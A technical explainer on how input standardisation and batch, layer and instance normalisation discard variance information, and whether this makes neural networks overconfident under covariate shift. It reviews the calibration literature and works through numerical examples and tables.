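# Normalisation and overconfidence under covariate shift: what scaling to zero mean and unit variance does to variance information

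## Standardisation, batch normalisation, covariate shift and overconfidence

Neural networks usually receive inputs scaled to zero mean and unit variance, and many also rescale their intermediate values. Such networks can stay confident on unfamiliar data even when most of their answers are wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image networks and tested the classifiers on satellite images with simulated cloud. They normalised the images in the usual way, scaling each colour band by its training-set statistics or by the scheme specified for the pretrained network. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15, but the classifiers remained so overconfident that withholding low-confidence predictions would have removed almost none of them.

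That routine scaling may be part of the cause. Thick cloud changes how bright an image is and how much its pixels vary, and a classifier could in principle lower its confidence in response, but not if scaling removes the change first. Lehmann and colleagues did not compare training with and without scaling, so they established the overconfidence but not its cause. Their results also suggest that scaling isn't the only cause, because the choice of pretrained network evidently matters a great deal too. On two datasets where every network received the same three colour bands, networks pretrained on satellite images had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.44 at the third grade of cloud, against 0.25 for networks pretrained on general photographs. On clean images the gaps were 0.023 and 0.024.

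### Standardisation

Standardisation acts on one feature (one kind of input number, such as a patient's age or the red value of a pixel) at a time:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the feature's mean over the training set and σ is its standard deviation. Both are fixed before the model is used. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.4914 from every red value and divides the result by 0.2023. A red value of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes about 2.0, whichever image it comes from.

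Features are standardised to help training. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* that standardisation removes differences in magnitude between features, so that an income in pounds doesn't dominate an age in years. It also speeds up learning, and for linear regression the speed-up can be calculated. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the error by repeated small changes to the weights. Its progress depends on the matrix H = E[xxᵀ], which holds the average products of the features with one another. The largest eigenvalue of H, λmax, limits the step size, because training diverges at a learning rate of 2/λmax or more. The ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, the condition number, governs how many steps training needs.

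If two uncorrelated features have mean zero and standard deviations of 100 and 1, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 10,000 and 1, so the condition number is 10,000. A step size small enough to keep the weight on the first feature from diverging barely moves the weight on the second. After standardisation both eigenvalues equal 1, and gradient descent with the right step size finishes in a single step. The argument applies only approximately to deep networks, because the inputs directly multiply only the first layer of weights. It is still a reason to scale the hidden layers as well, but one unrelated to confidence.

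### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, moved standardisation inside the network. Training runs on small groups of examples, or mini-batches. For one hidden feature with values x₁, …, xₘ across the mini-batch, the layer computes the batch mean μ_B and batch variance σ²_B, and outputs

BN(xᵢ) = γ · (xᵢ − μ_B) / √(σ²_B + ε) + β

The small constant ε, typically 0.00001, prevents division by zero when all the values are the same. Training adjusts the scale γ and the offset β along with the weights, because zero mean and unit variance do not suit every operation that follows. For example, a sigmoid function is nearly a straight line over the range where most of the standardised values fall. Setting γ to the feature's standard deviation and β to its mean restores the original values, so in principle the network loses no expressive power. In a convolutional network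 for images, a "feature" is a whole channel, the map of one filter's responses, and the mean and variance are computed over every position in the map and every image in the batch.

In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers*, standardising the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have mean 5 and variance 5, gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Standardising 20, 40, 60 and 80 gives the same four numbers, as does standardising 102, 104, 106 and 108.

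With batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier of the day in a fourteenth of the training steps. In the textbook's own test on LeNet, a small network, batch normalisation kept accuracy at about 85% or better for learning rates from 0.03 to 10. Without it, the network trained well only at rates between about 1 and 3.

A model in use often has to score one input at a time, and its answer should not depend on which other inputs happen to arrive alongside. Batch normalisation therefore has two modes. In training mode it uses the statistics of the current batch, and after each step it folds them into running averages:

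stored mean ← ρ · stored mean + (1 − ρ) · μ_B

The stored variance follows the same rule. With ρ at 0.9, the averages reflect roughly the last ten batches. In prediction mode the layer stops updating these statistics and applies them to every input, so it becomes a fixed linear function of each feature.

The difference between training mode and prediction mode matters when the data change. Suppose the stored mean and variance are both 5, and the values 20, 40, 60 and 80 arrive. Training mode would map them to the range −1.34 to 1.34, as above. Prediction mode maps them to the range 6.7 to 33.5, far outside what the later layers received in training. Prediction-time batch normalisation replaces the stored statistics with those of the current unlabelled batch, which restores the familiar range but also removes the evidence that the data changed.

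### Layer and instance normalisation

Other normalisation layers use the same formula but compute the mean and variance over different sets of values. Layer normalisation computes them over all the features of a single input or, in transformer language models, of a single token, or piece of text. Instance normalisation computes them over the positions in one channel of one input. The table applies each method, without ε or the learned scale and offset, to two inputs, A and B. Each input has two channels with two positions each, and every value in B is ten times its counterpart in A.

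| Input and channel | Raw values | Batch normalisation (training mode) | Layer normalisation | Instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, channel 1 | 1, 3 | −0.87, −0.70 | −1.34, −0.45 | −1, 1 |
| A, channel 2 | 5, 7 | −1.00, −0.93 | 0.45, 1.34 | −1, 1 |
| B, channel 1 | 10, 30 | −0.09, 1.66 | −1.34, −0.45 | −1, 1 |
| B, channel 2 | 50, 70 | 0.61, 1.33 | 0.45, 1.34 | −1, 1 |

Under batch normalisation A and B remain distinct. Layer normalisation makes them identical, and instance normalisation also erases the difference between the channels. Ioffe and Szegedy knew that earlier methods using statistics from a single example discard the absolute scale of the activations, and gave this as a reason to prefer statistics from the whole training set. Layer and instance normalisation have the advantage of not depending on the batch, so they need no stored statistics and compute the same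 function in training and in use. The term "per-input normalisation" covers both, along with group normalisation, which averages over a group of channels within one input.

### Covariate shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes between training and use while the relation of labels to inputs does not:

p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_use(y | x)

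A cat photographed in fog is still a cat, even if the training set has no foggy photographs. Real cases are seldom this clear. Lehmann and colleagues count the clouds in their images as covariate shift only to the extent that the label can still be recovered from the image. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The images differ between the two collections, but labelling practice may differ too. If it does, the relationship between image and label also changes, which the definition of covariate shift rules out.

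"Internal covariate shift" is different from covariate shift, despite the similar name. Ioffe and Szegedy used it for the drift in a layer's inputs *during* training, as updates change the weights of earlier layers, and they introduced batch normalisation to reduce that drift. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues undermined the idea that this is why the method works. They added unstable noise after the batch normalisation layers and found that it hardly affected training. They proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error vary more smoothly as the weights change. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* now include their account, although *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives the original one. Even if batch normalisation does reduce internal covariate shift, that would not in itself protect a trained model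 against covariate shift in its data.

### Confidence and calibration error

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The model's confidence is the largest of its class probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted class unchanged and raises the confidence to 0.87. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts a single logit z into the probability of "yes".

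A model is well calibrated if its predictions at confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration error measures the departure from this. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

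Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Six fall in a high-confidence bin with mean confidence 0.95, and three of those six are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.45. The other four have mean confidence 0.65, and three of them are correct, so the gap is 0.10. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.31.

The high bin in this example is overconfident and the low bin is underconfident, yet both add to the total because the formula uses only the size of each gap. Checking for overconfidence also requires the sign. Here mean confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident overall. Mild overconfidence is common. For example, the image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) had a mean confidence of 0.981 on 1,000 images and was right on 92.4% of them.

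A model can also have a low calibration error and still be confident when it is wrong. One of the chest X-ray models of Zhang, Lam and colleagues had a calibration error of only 0.022 for collapsed lung on the new collection, but its mean confidence on the cases it got wrong was 0.83. These errors were so rare that they barely affected the calibration error, which is an average over all cases.

### What happens to calibration as the shift grows

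Most experiments on this subject use artificial corruption because it lets the experimenter control the size of the shift. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced the two standard benchmarks in 2019. CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The labels do not change. Some corruptions alter brightness or contrast, which directly affects the mean and spread that normalisation uses.

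*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of calibration on corrupted images, covering 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as intensity rose, for every method of estimating uncertainty tested. For a plain network on corrupted CIFAR-10, the median calibration error was 0.127, and on the worst quarter of the corrupted test sets it was 0.288 or more. For ImageNet, the figures were 0.102 and 0.164. Good calibration on clean test images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks helped most on both datasets, reducing the medians to 0.037 and 0.032, but the error still grew with the shift.

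One of their comparisons incidentally involves normalisation. On CIFAR-10 they also tested a network that holds a probability distribution over some of its weights instead of single values, and they removed batch normalisation to get it to train. Its median calibration error was 0.064, half that of the plain network. They also changed the activation function and the initialisation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change, including the removal of batch normalisation.

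The pattern still holds in 2026. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10. Its calibration error was 4.16% on clean images and 22.60% on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, while its accuracy fell from about 95% to 75%. A small vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation, had much lower calibration error and higher accuracy on both sets, but its calibration error still rose from 0.75% to 5.47% and its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 90.2%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the shift is a change of hospital, the calibration error of the same kind of transformer rose from 6.71% to 16.27%.

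Calibration can evidently deteriorate under shift without batch normalisation. It is harder to tell from these numbers whether batch normalisation makes the deterioration worse, because the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet and the ResNet-50 was trained from scratch. Both models received standardised inputs, so the comparison gives no evidence about the effect of input scaling.

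## What variance information each kind of normalisation removes

The claim that scaling makes networks overconfident under covariate shift rests on three premises: variance carries a cue to uncertainty, normalisation removes that cue, and the network has no other way to lower its confidence on shifted inputs. Nobody appears to have published a paper that states all three or an experiment that tests them together.

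The closest paper is *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), which examines the hidden activations of deep networks to find out why they stay overconfident when the inputs shift. Its remedy, prediction-time batch normalisation, removes more variance information than ordinary batch normalisation does. If missing variance information were the only cause of overconfidence, this remedy should make it worse.

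The networks in *Parameters Estimation for the Cosmic Microwave Background with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimate cosmological quantities and a margin of error for each. In the one architecture with batch normalisation, no adjustment of the training settings brought those margins into line with the actual errors. The paper attributes this to the normalisation layers, because they hold activations near zero mean and unit variance whatever the settings. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a difference between architectures and doesn't involve covariate shift.

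*Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Variational Inference* (2018) reports measurements from image classifiers that also estimate how noisy the data are. Adding Gaussian noise at four levels, from 0 to 0.3, left that estimate unchanged to six decimal places. The paper attributes this to the classifiers normalising their outputs within a batch, since every image in a batch had received the same amount of noise. Normalisation apparently removed a cue to the noise level, but it acted on the outputs, and the estimate concerns noise in the data rather than confidence in a class.

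The results on calibration conflict. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that adding batch normalisation to a six-layer convolutional network worsened its calibration while slightly improving its accuracy, but did not establish why. *Improving Model Accuracy for Imbalanced Image Classification Tasks* (2020) added a final batch normalisation layer to a classifier of plant images and found much lower calibration error. Neither comparison tested calibration under covariate shift.

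### Four meanings of "variance information"

Whether normalisation removes the cue depends on which variance one has in mind:

- the relative spread of features across the training set (incomes vary by thousands, ages by tens)
- the spread or amplitude within one input, such as the contrast of a photograph
- the spread of a batch, meaning how much a feature varies among inputs that the network processes together
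- the noise variance of the target, meaning how widely the labels scatter around their mean for a given input

There is some evidence that amplitude helps identify unfamiliar inputs, at least inside the network. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) found that inputs from outside the training distribution tend to produce feature vectors with smaller norms than familiar inputs do, even after ordinary training. But a variance that is a useful cue under one kind of shift can be misleading under another. *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing* (2025) split each input into patches and measured how much the predictions for the patches disagreed. This disagreement was positively correlated with uncertainty under Gaussian noise but negatively correlated with it under affine distortions.

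Noise variance is a poor cue for detecting covariate shift. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), the estimated noise variance stayed roughly constant on unrelated test sets, while the model's uncertainty about its weights rose considerably. This is expected, because covariate shift by definition does not change how labels depend on inputs. A network could predict the noise variance perfectly without indicating that an input is unlike anything in its training set.

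### Standardisation with fixed constants

Anyone who knows the two constants can undo standardisation:

x = σ · x̂ + μ

Multiplying by the training set's standard deviation and adding its mean turns the standardised CIFAR-10 red value of 2.02 back into 0.9, so inputs that differ before standardisation also differ after it. The training set as a whole has unit variance, but a single image need not. If fog halves the standard deviation of one image's red values from 0.20 to 0.10, their standard deviation after standardisation falls from 0.99 to 0.49.

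The network's first layer can also absorb the scaling. A weight w and an offset b, applied to the standardised feature, give

w · x̂ + b = (w/σ) · x + (b − wμ/σ)

which is what a different weight and offset would give on the raw feature. A network with standardised inputs can therefore represent exactly the same functions as one with raw inputs, including any function whose confidence falls in fog. Where Lehmann and colleagues scaled their satellite images by training-set statistics, the effect of cloud on brightness and contrast therefore reached the networks intact, and missing input information can't explain the overconfidence.

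Standardisation hides how much the features varied relative to one another in the training set. If two features have standard deviations of 100 and 1, the scaled data no longer show which varied more, and training may rely more on the one that varied less. Shifted inputs are no harder to spot, because scaling expresses each shift in training-set standard deviations, which is a sensible measure of how unusual a value is. A shift of 5 units becomes 0.05 for the first feature and 5 for the second.

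### Normalising an input by its own statistics

Per-input normalisation can't be undone in this way, because the layer discards each input's mean and variance after use. The earlier example normalised one feature across four inputs, whereas layer normalisation works across the features of a single input. An input with features 2, 4, 6, 8 and another with features 20, 40, 60, 80 both become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34. A later layer that receives only these numbers can't distinguish the two inputs, whatever its weights, so it can't use their difference in amplitude as a cue.

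*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes layer normalisation as an operation on a vector with d entries. The layer subtracts the mean, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), and rescales the remainder to length √d. For the input 2, 4, 6, 8, the remainder is −3, −1, 1, 3, with length 4.47. Multiplying the input by ten gives a remainder with the same direction and length 44.7, and the layer rescales both remainders to length 2. It therefore discards the offset and amplitude of each input, though these are only two numbers even for a hidden vector with 4,096 entries.

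Gupta and colleagues also measured how much these numbers vary by passing a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and recording the hidden vectors before and after each normalisation layer. Before normalisation, the vectors had on average almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), so subtracting the mean changed them little. Their lengths varied widely, and normalisation cut the standard deviation of the lengths by a factor of 10 to 100. The measurements don't show whether the lengths were related to uncertainty. For time series, *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) argues that removing the scale and offset of an input window discards potentially predictive context.

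The learned scale γ and offset β can't repair the loss, because they are the same for every input, and identical vectors remain identical after identical treatment. The small constant ε lets a trace of amplitude through. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives how the output of layer normalisation responds to small changes in the input. It follows from the formula that a change in the offset has no effect at all, and that ε reduces the effect of a change in amplitude to a fraction

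ε / (σ² + ε)

of what it would be if σ stayed fixed. For 2, 4, 6, 8, with a variance of 5 and ε at 0.00001, the fraction is two millionths. It reaches one half only when the variance within the input is itself as small as ε, as in an almost blank image.

Unlike the input's amplitude, noise in the input still affects a normalisation layer's output. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026), which tracks variance through a network layer by layer, notes that the mean of a normalisation layer's output depends on the variance of its input. Noise increases the standard deviation the layer divides by, so the underlying signal becomes smaller. Suppose the features 2, 4, 6 and 8 each gain independent noise with variance 20. The expected variance across the four features rises from 5 to 20, and the signal shrinks to roughly half its noise-free size: −0.67, −0.22,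 0.22, 0.67. Later layers could in principle respond to this weaker signal with lower confidence.

### Batch normalisation in its two modes

In training mode, batch normalisation discards each feature's mean and spread across the batch. *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training* (2019) shows that it discards nothing else, because storing these two statistics is enough to recover the original values. The layer therefore removes any shift in location or scale that the whole batch shares. If fog dims every image equally, the layer outputs the same range of values as on a clear day, but an image that is the only one dimmed still differs from the rest.

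No standardised value in a batch of m can exceed √(m − 1), which limits how far one value can stand out. In the batch 2, 4, 6, 80, the last value becomes 1.73, practically the maximum for a batch of four. In the earlier example, the same 80 became 33.5 in prediction mode. The limit matters less for larger batches (it is 11.3 for a batch of 128) and hardly at all in convolutional layers, which pool thousands of positions. Outliers evidently remain visible during training. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compared networks with and without batch normalisation and found that batch normalisation strengthened the memorisation of outliers, which could hardly happen if the layer had made them indistinguishable from other examples.

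In prediction mode, the layer is invertible for the same reason that standardisation is, unless training has driven a feature's γ to zero. A shifted batch keeps its shifted mean and altered spread.

Some of the scale that batch normalisation removes carries no information about the input. *Unit-Consistent (UC) Adjoint for GSD and Backprop in Deep Learning Applications* (2026) describes normalisation layers as removing degrees of freedom that correspond to arbitrary scaling of hidden representations. If every weight in a layer grows tenfold, the activations grow tenfold on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The stored standard deviation also grows tenfold once the running averages have updated, so dividing by it cancels this growth, though it doesn't cancel a tenfold change in a single input.

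Papers that disagree about whether γ and β restore what batch normalisation removes are answering different questions. Gupta and colleagues note that γ and β can restore a feature's usual spread. They can't restore the differences between training batches, because they don't change from batch to batch. The small constant matters only for a feature that hardly varies within a batch, where it keeps the normalised variance well below 1.

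Monte Carlo batch normalisation uses the variation between batches to estimate uncertainty. It repeats a prediction many times, each time with the statistics of a different random training batch, and uses the spread of the predictions as the measure of uncertainty. *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2020) found that with larger batches the method can't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Large random batches all have nearly the same mean and variance, so the predictions barely differ.

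A cue can also survive in the hidden layers without affecting the final confidence. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) attaches small predictors to compact networks. Each predictor estimates a layer's activations from those of the layer before, and a large error indicates uncertainty. Rescaling a channel, as batch normalisation does, leaves this score unchanged, because the predictor learns the channel's usual spread as well as its mean. The score indicated more uncertainty for a failure than for a correct prediction about nine times in ten. Lamaakal and colleagues report that corrupted inputs often produce atypical activations while the network's confidence stays high.

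### The target's noise variance

Input scaling can remove the information a model needs to predict the noise in the labels, though it can't change the noise itself. In a synthetic example from *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025), the noise variance is x/10, training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and test inputs run up to 1. The noise variance at x = 1 is therefore twice the largest value in training. Standardisation turns x = 1 into about 5.2, from which a model can still work out the noise variance. Layer normalisation would turn every input into 0, because a single feature always equals its own mean.

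The table shows how each operation affects each kind of variance information. The last column covers noise that depends on the input's amplitude.

| Operation | Relative spread of features in the training set | Amplitude within one input | Spread of the batch | Amplitude-dependent noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Hidden from training | Kept | Kept | Predictable |
| Batch normalisation, training mode | Replaced by learned scale | Kept relative to the batch | Removed | Predictable only relative to the batch |
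| Batch normalisation, prediction mode | Replaced by learned scale | Kept | Kept | Predictable |
| Prediction-time batch normalisation | Replaced by learned scale | Kept relative to the batch | Removed | Predictable only relative to the batch |
| Layer normalisation | Partly kept | Removed | Removed where it reflects amplitude | Not predictable |
| Instance normalisation | Replaced by learned scale | Removed | Removed where it reflects amplitude | Not predictable |

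### Does batch normalisation blur clear and ambiguous examples?

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argue in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation loses information a classifier needs. The layer gives every feature the same mean and variance, which suppresses the information they contained, and γ and β can't restore it because the statistics depend on the whole batch. Changing one example in a batch changes the representation of all the others, and further layers amplify the difference. They also argue that normalisation makes it harder to separate clear examples, which should have a large margin between the right class and the rest, from ambiguous ones, which should have a small margin.

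One example uses points on two circles of different radius, where the radius determines the class. In a linear network with random weights, the classes have mixed by the fourteenth layer if the network uses batch normalisation, but stay separate at any depth without normalisation.

Their main experiments compare the accuracy of similar networks with and without batch normalisation on clean images, images with Gaussian noise, and images with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes designed to cause errors. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent without and then with batch normalisation. The strength of the noise and attack varies between datasets, so only comparisons within a cell are meaningful.

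| Data and network | Clean | Noise | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), small fully connected network | 98.0 → 97.9 | 93.0 → 76.6 | 66.7 → 22.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers), VGG8 | 92.6 → 94.5 | 83.6 → 78.1 | 27 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 79 → 73 | 53 → 36 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (one such layer → many) | 94.6 → 95.9 | 69 → 58 | 20 → 15 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 (right class among top five) | 90.4 → 91.5 | 60.7 → 65.4 | 32.8 → 22.0 |

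The adversarial result is consistent, but the noise result varies by dataset and network. On ImageNet, batch normalisation improved accuracy under noise in three of four VGG networks. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced accuracy for every type of noise, though the average error over all 19 corruptions rose by only about 2 percentage points. The contrast corruption is the most relevant here because it directly changes the spread of pixel values within an image. Under that corruption, batch normalisation lowered VGG8's accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the WideResNet's by 4.9.

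Another problem for the argument about information is that batch normalisation is invertible in prediction mode, which researchers normally use when they test networks. A clear and an ambiguous example that differ when they enter a normalisation layer therefore still differ when they leave it. The circles show a real loss, but it arises when the layer uses the statistics of the current batch. At most, then, batch normalisation makes the network fragile by changing which weights it learns.

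Galloway and colleagues' own estimates of information don't support their argument either. They measured how many bits the output of networks trained on MNIST retained about the input. Every batch-normalised network retained at least 4.26 bits, and networks without normalisation almost always retained about that much or less. If normalisation were the step that loses information, one would expect the networks without it to retain more.

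Later papers explain the fragility in other ways. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) attributes it to "non-robust features", patterns that help on clean images but are easily disturbed by small perturbations. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that stacked batch normalisation layers can move some pairs of almost identical inputs apart exponentially with depth, even when the weights do not stretch their inputs. This happens even though normalising with current statistics cancels a uniform rescaling of the input. It is a worst case, and the typical random pairs tested in the paper showed almost no such growth.

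In the dangerous pairs, one input has linearly dependent columns and the other has columns that are nearly dependent. The columns of real images are close to linearly dependent because a few patterns account for most of an image's content. Soleymani and colleagues therefore compared noise that adds new patterns to an image with equally strong noise that only changes the weight of existing ones. Noise in individual pixels, which adds new patterns, reduced accuracy much more.

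It also caused larger falls in confidence, so batch-normalised networks can become less confident on corrupted inputs, which counts against a strict form of the claim. Their confidence may still not fall enough. In one of the paper's examples, the network misclassifies a noisy digit with relatively high confidence. Galloway and colleagues measured only accuracy, as did Soleymani and colleagues, who compared batch-normalised networks with matched networks that had no batch normalisation. In that comparison, the normalised networks often stayed accurate at low noise but then lost accuracy more abruptly as noise increased. Accuracy results alone can't establish whether removing the layers makes confidence fall more appropriately.

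### What batch normalisation blocks during training

Keeping a cue is no use if training never teaches the network to respond to it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Normalization Is Blind to the First and Second Derivatives*, proved that batch normalisation prevents some information about the loss (the error that training reduces) from reaching earlier layers. The simplest case has one feature, with standardised values y₁, …, yₙ across a batch, and the same loss formula for every example. Close to zero, the loss on each example is approximately c + g·yᵢ + ½h·yᵢ², where g and h are its first and second derivatives. The standardised values always sum to 0 and their squares always sum to n (ignoring ε), so the total loss is

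Σᵢ (c + g·yᵢ + ½h·yᵢ²) = n·c + ½h·n

The earlier layers can't change this total, so neither g nor h influences their weights. Training can't make those layers alter the mean or spread of the batch, because standardising would undo the change. With several features, some information about their interactions still gets through, as do third and higher derivatives. The learned scale γ still receives some of the effect of g, but the layers before it do not.

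Zhou and colleagues checked the theorem on a small network with artificial loss functions. Removing the first- or second-derivative term changed the training signal to earlier layers by less than one part in a million, which they attributed to rounding. Removing the third-derivative term changed it by about half.

The effect is clearest in generative models, which apply one loss formula to every example. RealNVP, a model that assigns a likelihood to each image, should give real handwritten digits a higher likelihood than blends of two digits. With batch normalisation, the likelihoods barely differed, while with layer normalisation the real digits usually had a much higher likelihood. The batch normalisation result is close to a failure to recognise unfamiliar inputs, though likelihood isn't the same as a classifier's confidence.

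Ordinary classifiers are much less affected. Their batches mix examples with different labels, and therefore different loss formulas, and batch normalisation removes only the average of the derivatives and keeps each example's difference from that average. When Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers, the networks with batch normalisation separated the classes well on mixed batches, which are the usual practice, but poorly when each batch held a single class.

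## Why unit-variance scaling favours low-variance features

Standardisation can change which features a model relies on, even though it preserves the differences between inputs. *Counterbalancing Teacher* (Taghanaki et al., 2022) argues that batch normalisation pushes networks to rely on low-variance features specific to the training data, and so makes them less accurate on other data. The paper proves a version of this for linear models with scaled inputs and conjectures that it extends to the hidden layers of deep networks. Its argument concerns accuracy, but a small example shows how the same mechanism could produce overconfidence.

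### Scaling changes the cost of each weight

A linear model with more weights than training examples can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways, and gradient descent settles on one of them. If the weights start at zero, every step adds some multiple of the training inputs, so the final weight vector is itself a combination of training inputs. Any other exact solution differs from it by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, which leaves the training predictions unchanged and only adds length. Gradient descent therefore arrives at the minimum-norm solution:

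minimise Σⱼ wⱼ² subject to w · xᵢ = yᵢ for every training example i

Now divide each feature by its standard deviation σⱼ before training. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights v that fit the scaled features:

minimise Σⱼ vⱼ² subject to Σⱼ vⱼ · (xᵢⱼ / σⱼ) = yᵢ for every i

A weight vⱼ on the scaled feature has the same effect as a weight wⱼ = vⱼ/σⱼ on the raw one. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, use the same conversion to compare models fitted under different scalings. Substituting vⱼ = σⱼwⱼ gives the scaled problem in raw units:

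minimise Σⱼ σⱼ² wⱼ² subject to w · xᵢ = yᵢ for every i

Scaling leaves the constraints unchanged, so both models fit the training data perfectly. It changes only how much each weight adds to the sum of squared weights. For a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, a raw weight of 10 adds 100 to the sum before scaling and 1 after. This removes a disadvantage for low-variance features but doesn't give them an advantage over the others.

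### A two-feature example

For example, a training set might contain two points, (1, 0.1) labelled +1 and (−1, −0.1) labelled −1. Both features have mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. Either feature alone separates the classes. Fitting either point exactly requires w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1, so infinitely many weight vectors fit both.

On raw features, the minimum-norm solution has weights (0.990, 0.099), and the high-variance feature supplies 99% of each training prediction. After scaling, the training points become (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so each feature supplies half of each training prediction, with scaled weights of (0.5, 0.5). In raw units, these weights are (0.5, 5).

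If we treat the outputs as logits, both models classify the training points correctly with 73% confidence, so they fit the training data equally well. Their predictions differ once the inputs shift. The table lists several shifts of the negative point, for which the correct logit is negative.

| Shift of the negative point | Model trained on raw features | Model trained on scaled features |
|---|---|---|
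| None | −1.00, right with 73% confidence | −1.00, right with 73% confidence |
| Low-variance feature +1 | −0.90, right with 71% | +4.00, wrong with 98% |
| Low-variance feature −1 | −1.10, right with 75% | −6.00, right with 99.8% |
| Low-variance feature +0.1 | −0.99, right with 73% | −0.50, right with 62% |
| High-variance feature +1 | −0.01, right with 50% | −0.50, right with 62% |
| High-variance feature +1.5 | +0.49, wrong with 62% | −0.25, right with 56% |

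A shift of 1 in either direction in the low-variance feature makes the scaled model more confident. If shifts of +1 and −1 are equally common, the scaled model is right half the time but has a mean confidence of 99%, so its calibration error is 0.49. The raw model is right every time with a mean confidence of 73%, so it is underconfident.

The scaled model still has evidence of the shift. After standardisation, the low-variance feature of the point shifted by +1 has the value 9, which is nine standard deviations from its training mean. A more flexible model could lower its confidence in response to this value, but with a single linear weight, the scaled model can only treat it as very strong support for the positive class. A Bayesian version, which averages over many possible weight vectors, would be less confident. The overconfidence in this example therefore comes from the weights that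 training selects.

The lower rows of the table show that the result depends on which feature moves. When the high-variance feature shifts by 1.5, the raw model, not the scaled one, gets the answer wrong. Among all exact solutions, the raw model minimises the worst-case change in logit for shifts measured in raw units, and the scaled model minimises it for shifts measured in training-set standard deviations. The argument about low-variance features therefore also requires that covariate shift moves those features far relative to their spread in training. That seems plausible for a feature that barely varied only because all the training data came from one hospital or one camera, but much less plausible for a quantity that hardly varies anywhere.

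### The maximum-margin version

Classifiers usually train on a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which has no exact solution to reach, because larger logits of the right sign always lower it a little further. If some linear boundary separates the classes, the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. As Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) recount in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, earlier work established that this direction is the one with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training points. Equivalently, the model solves

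minimise Σⱼ wⱼ² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i

and scaling replaces wⱼ² by σⱼ²wⱼ², exactly as before. In the example, both training points lie on the margin, so the solutions again point along (0.990, 0.099) and (0.5, 5).

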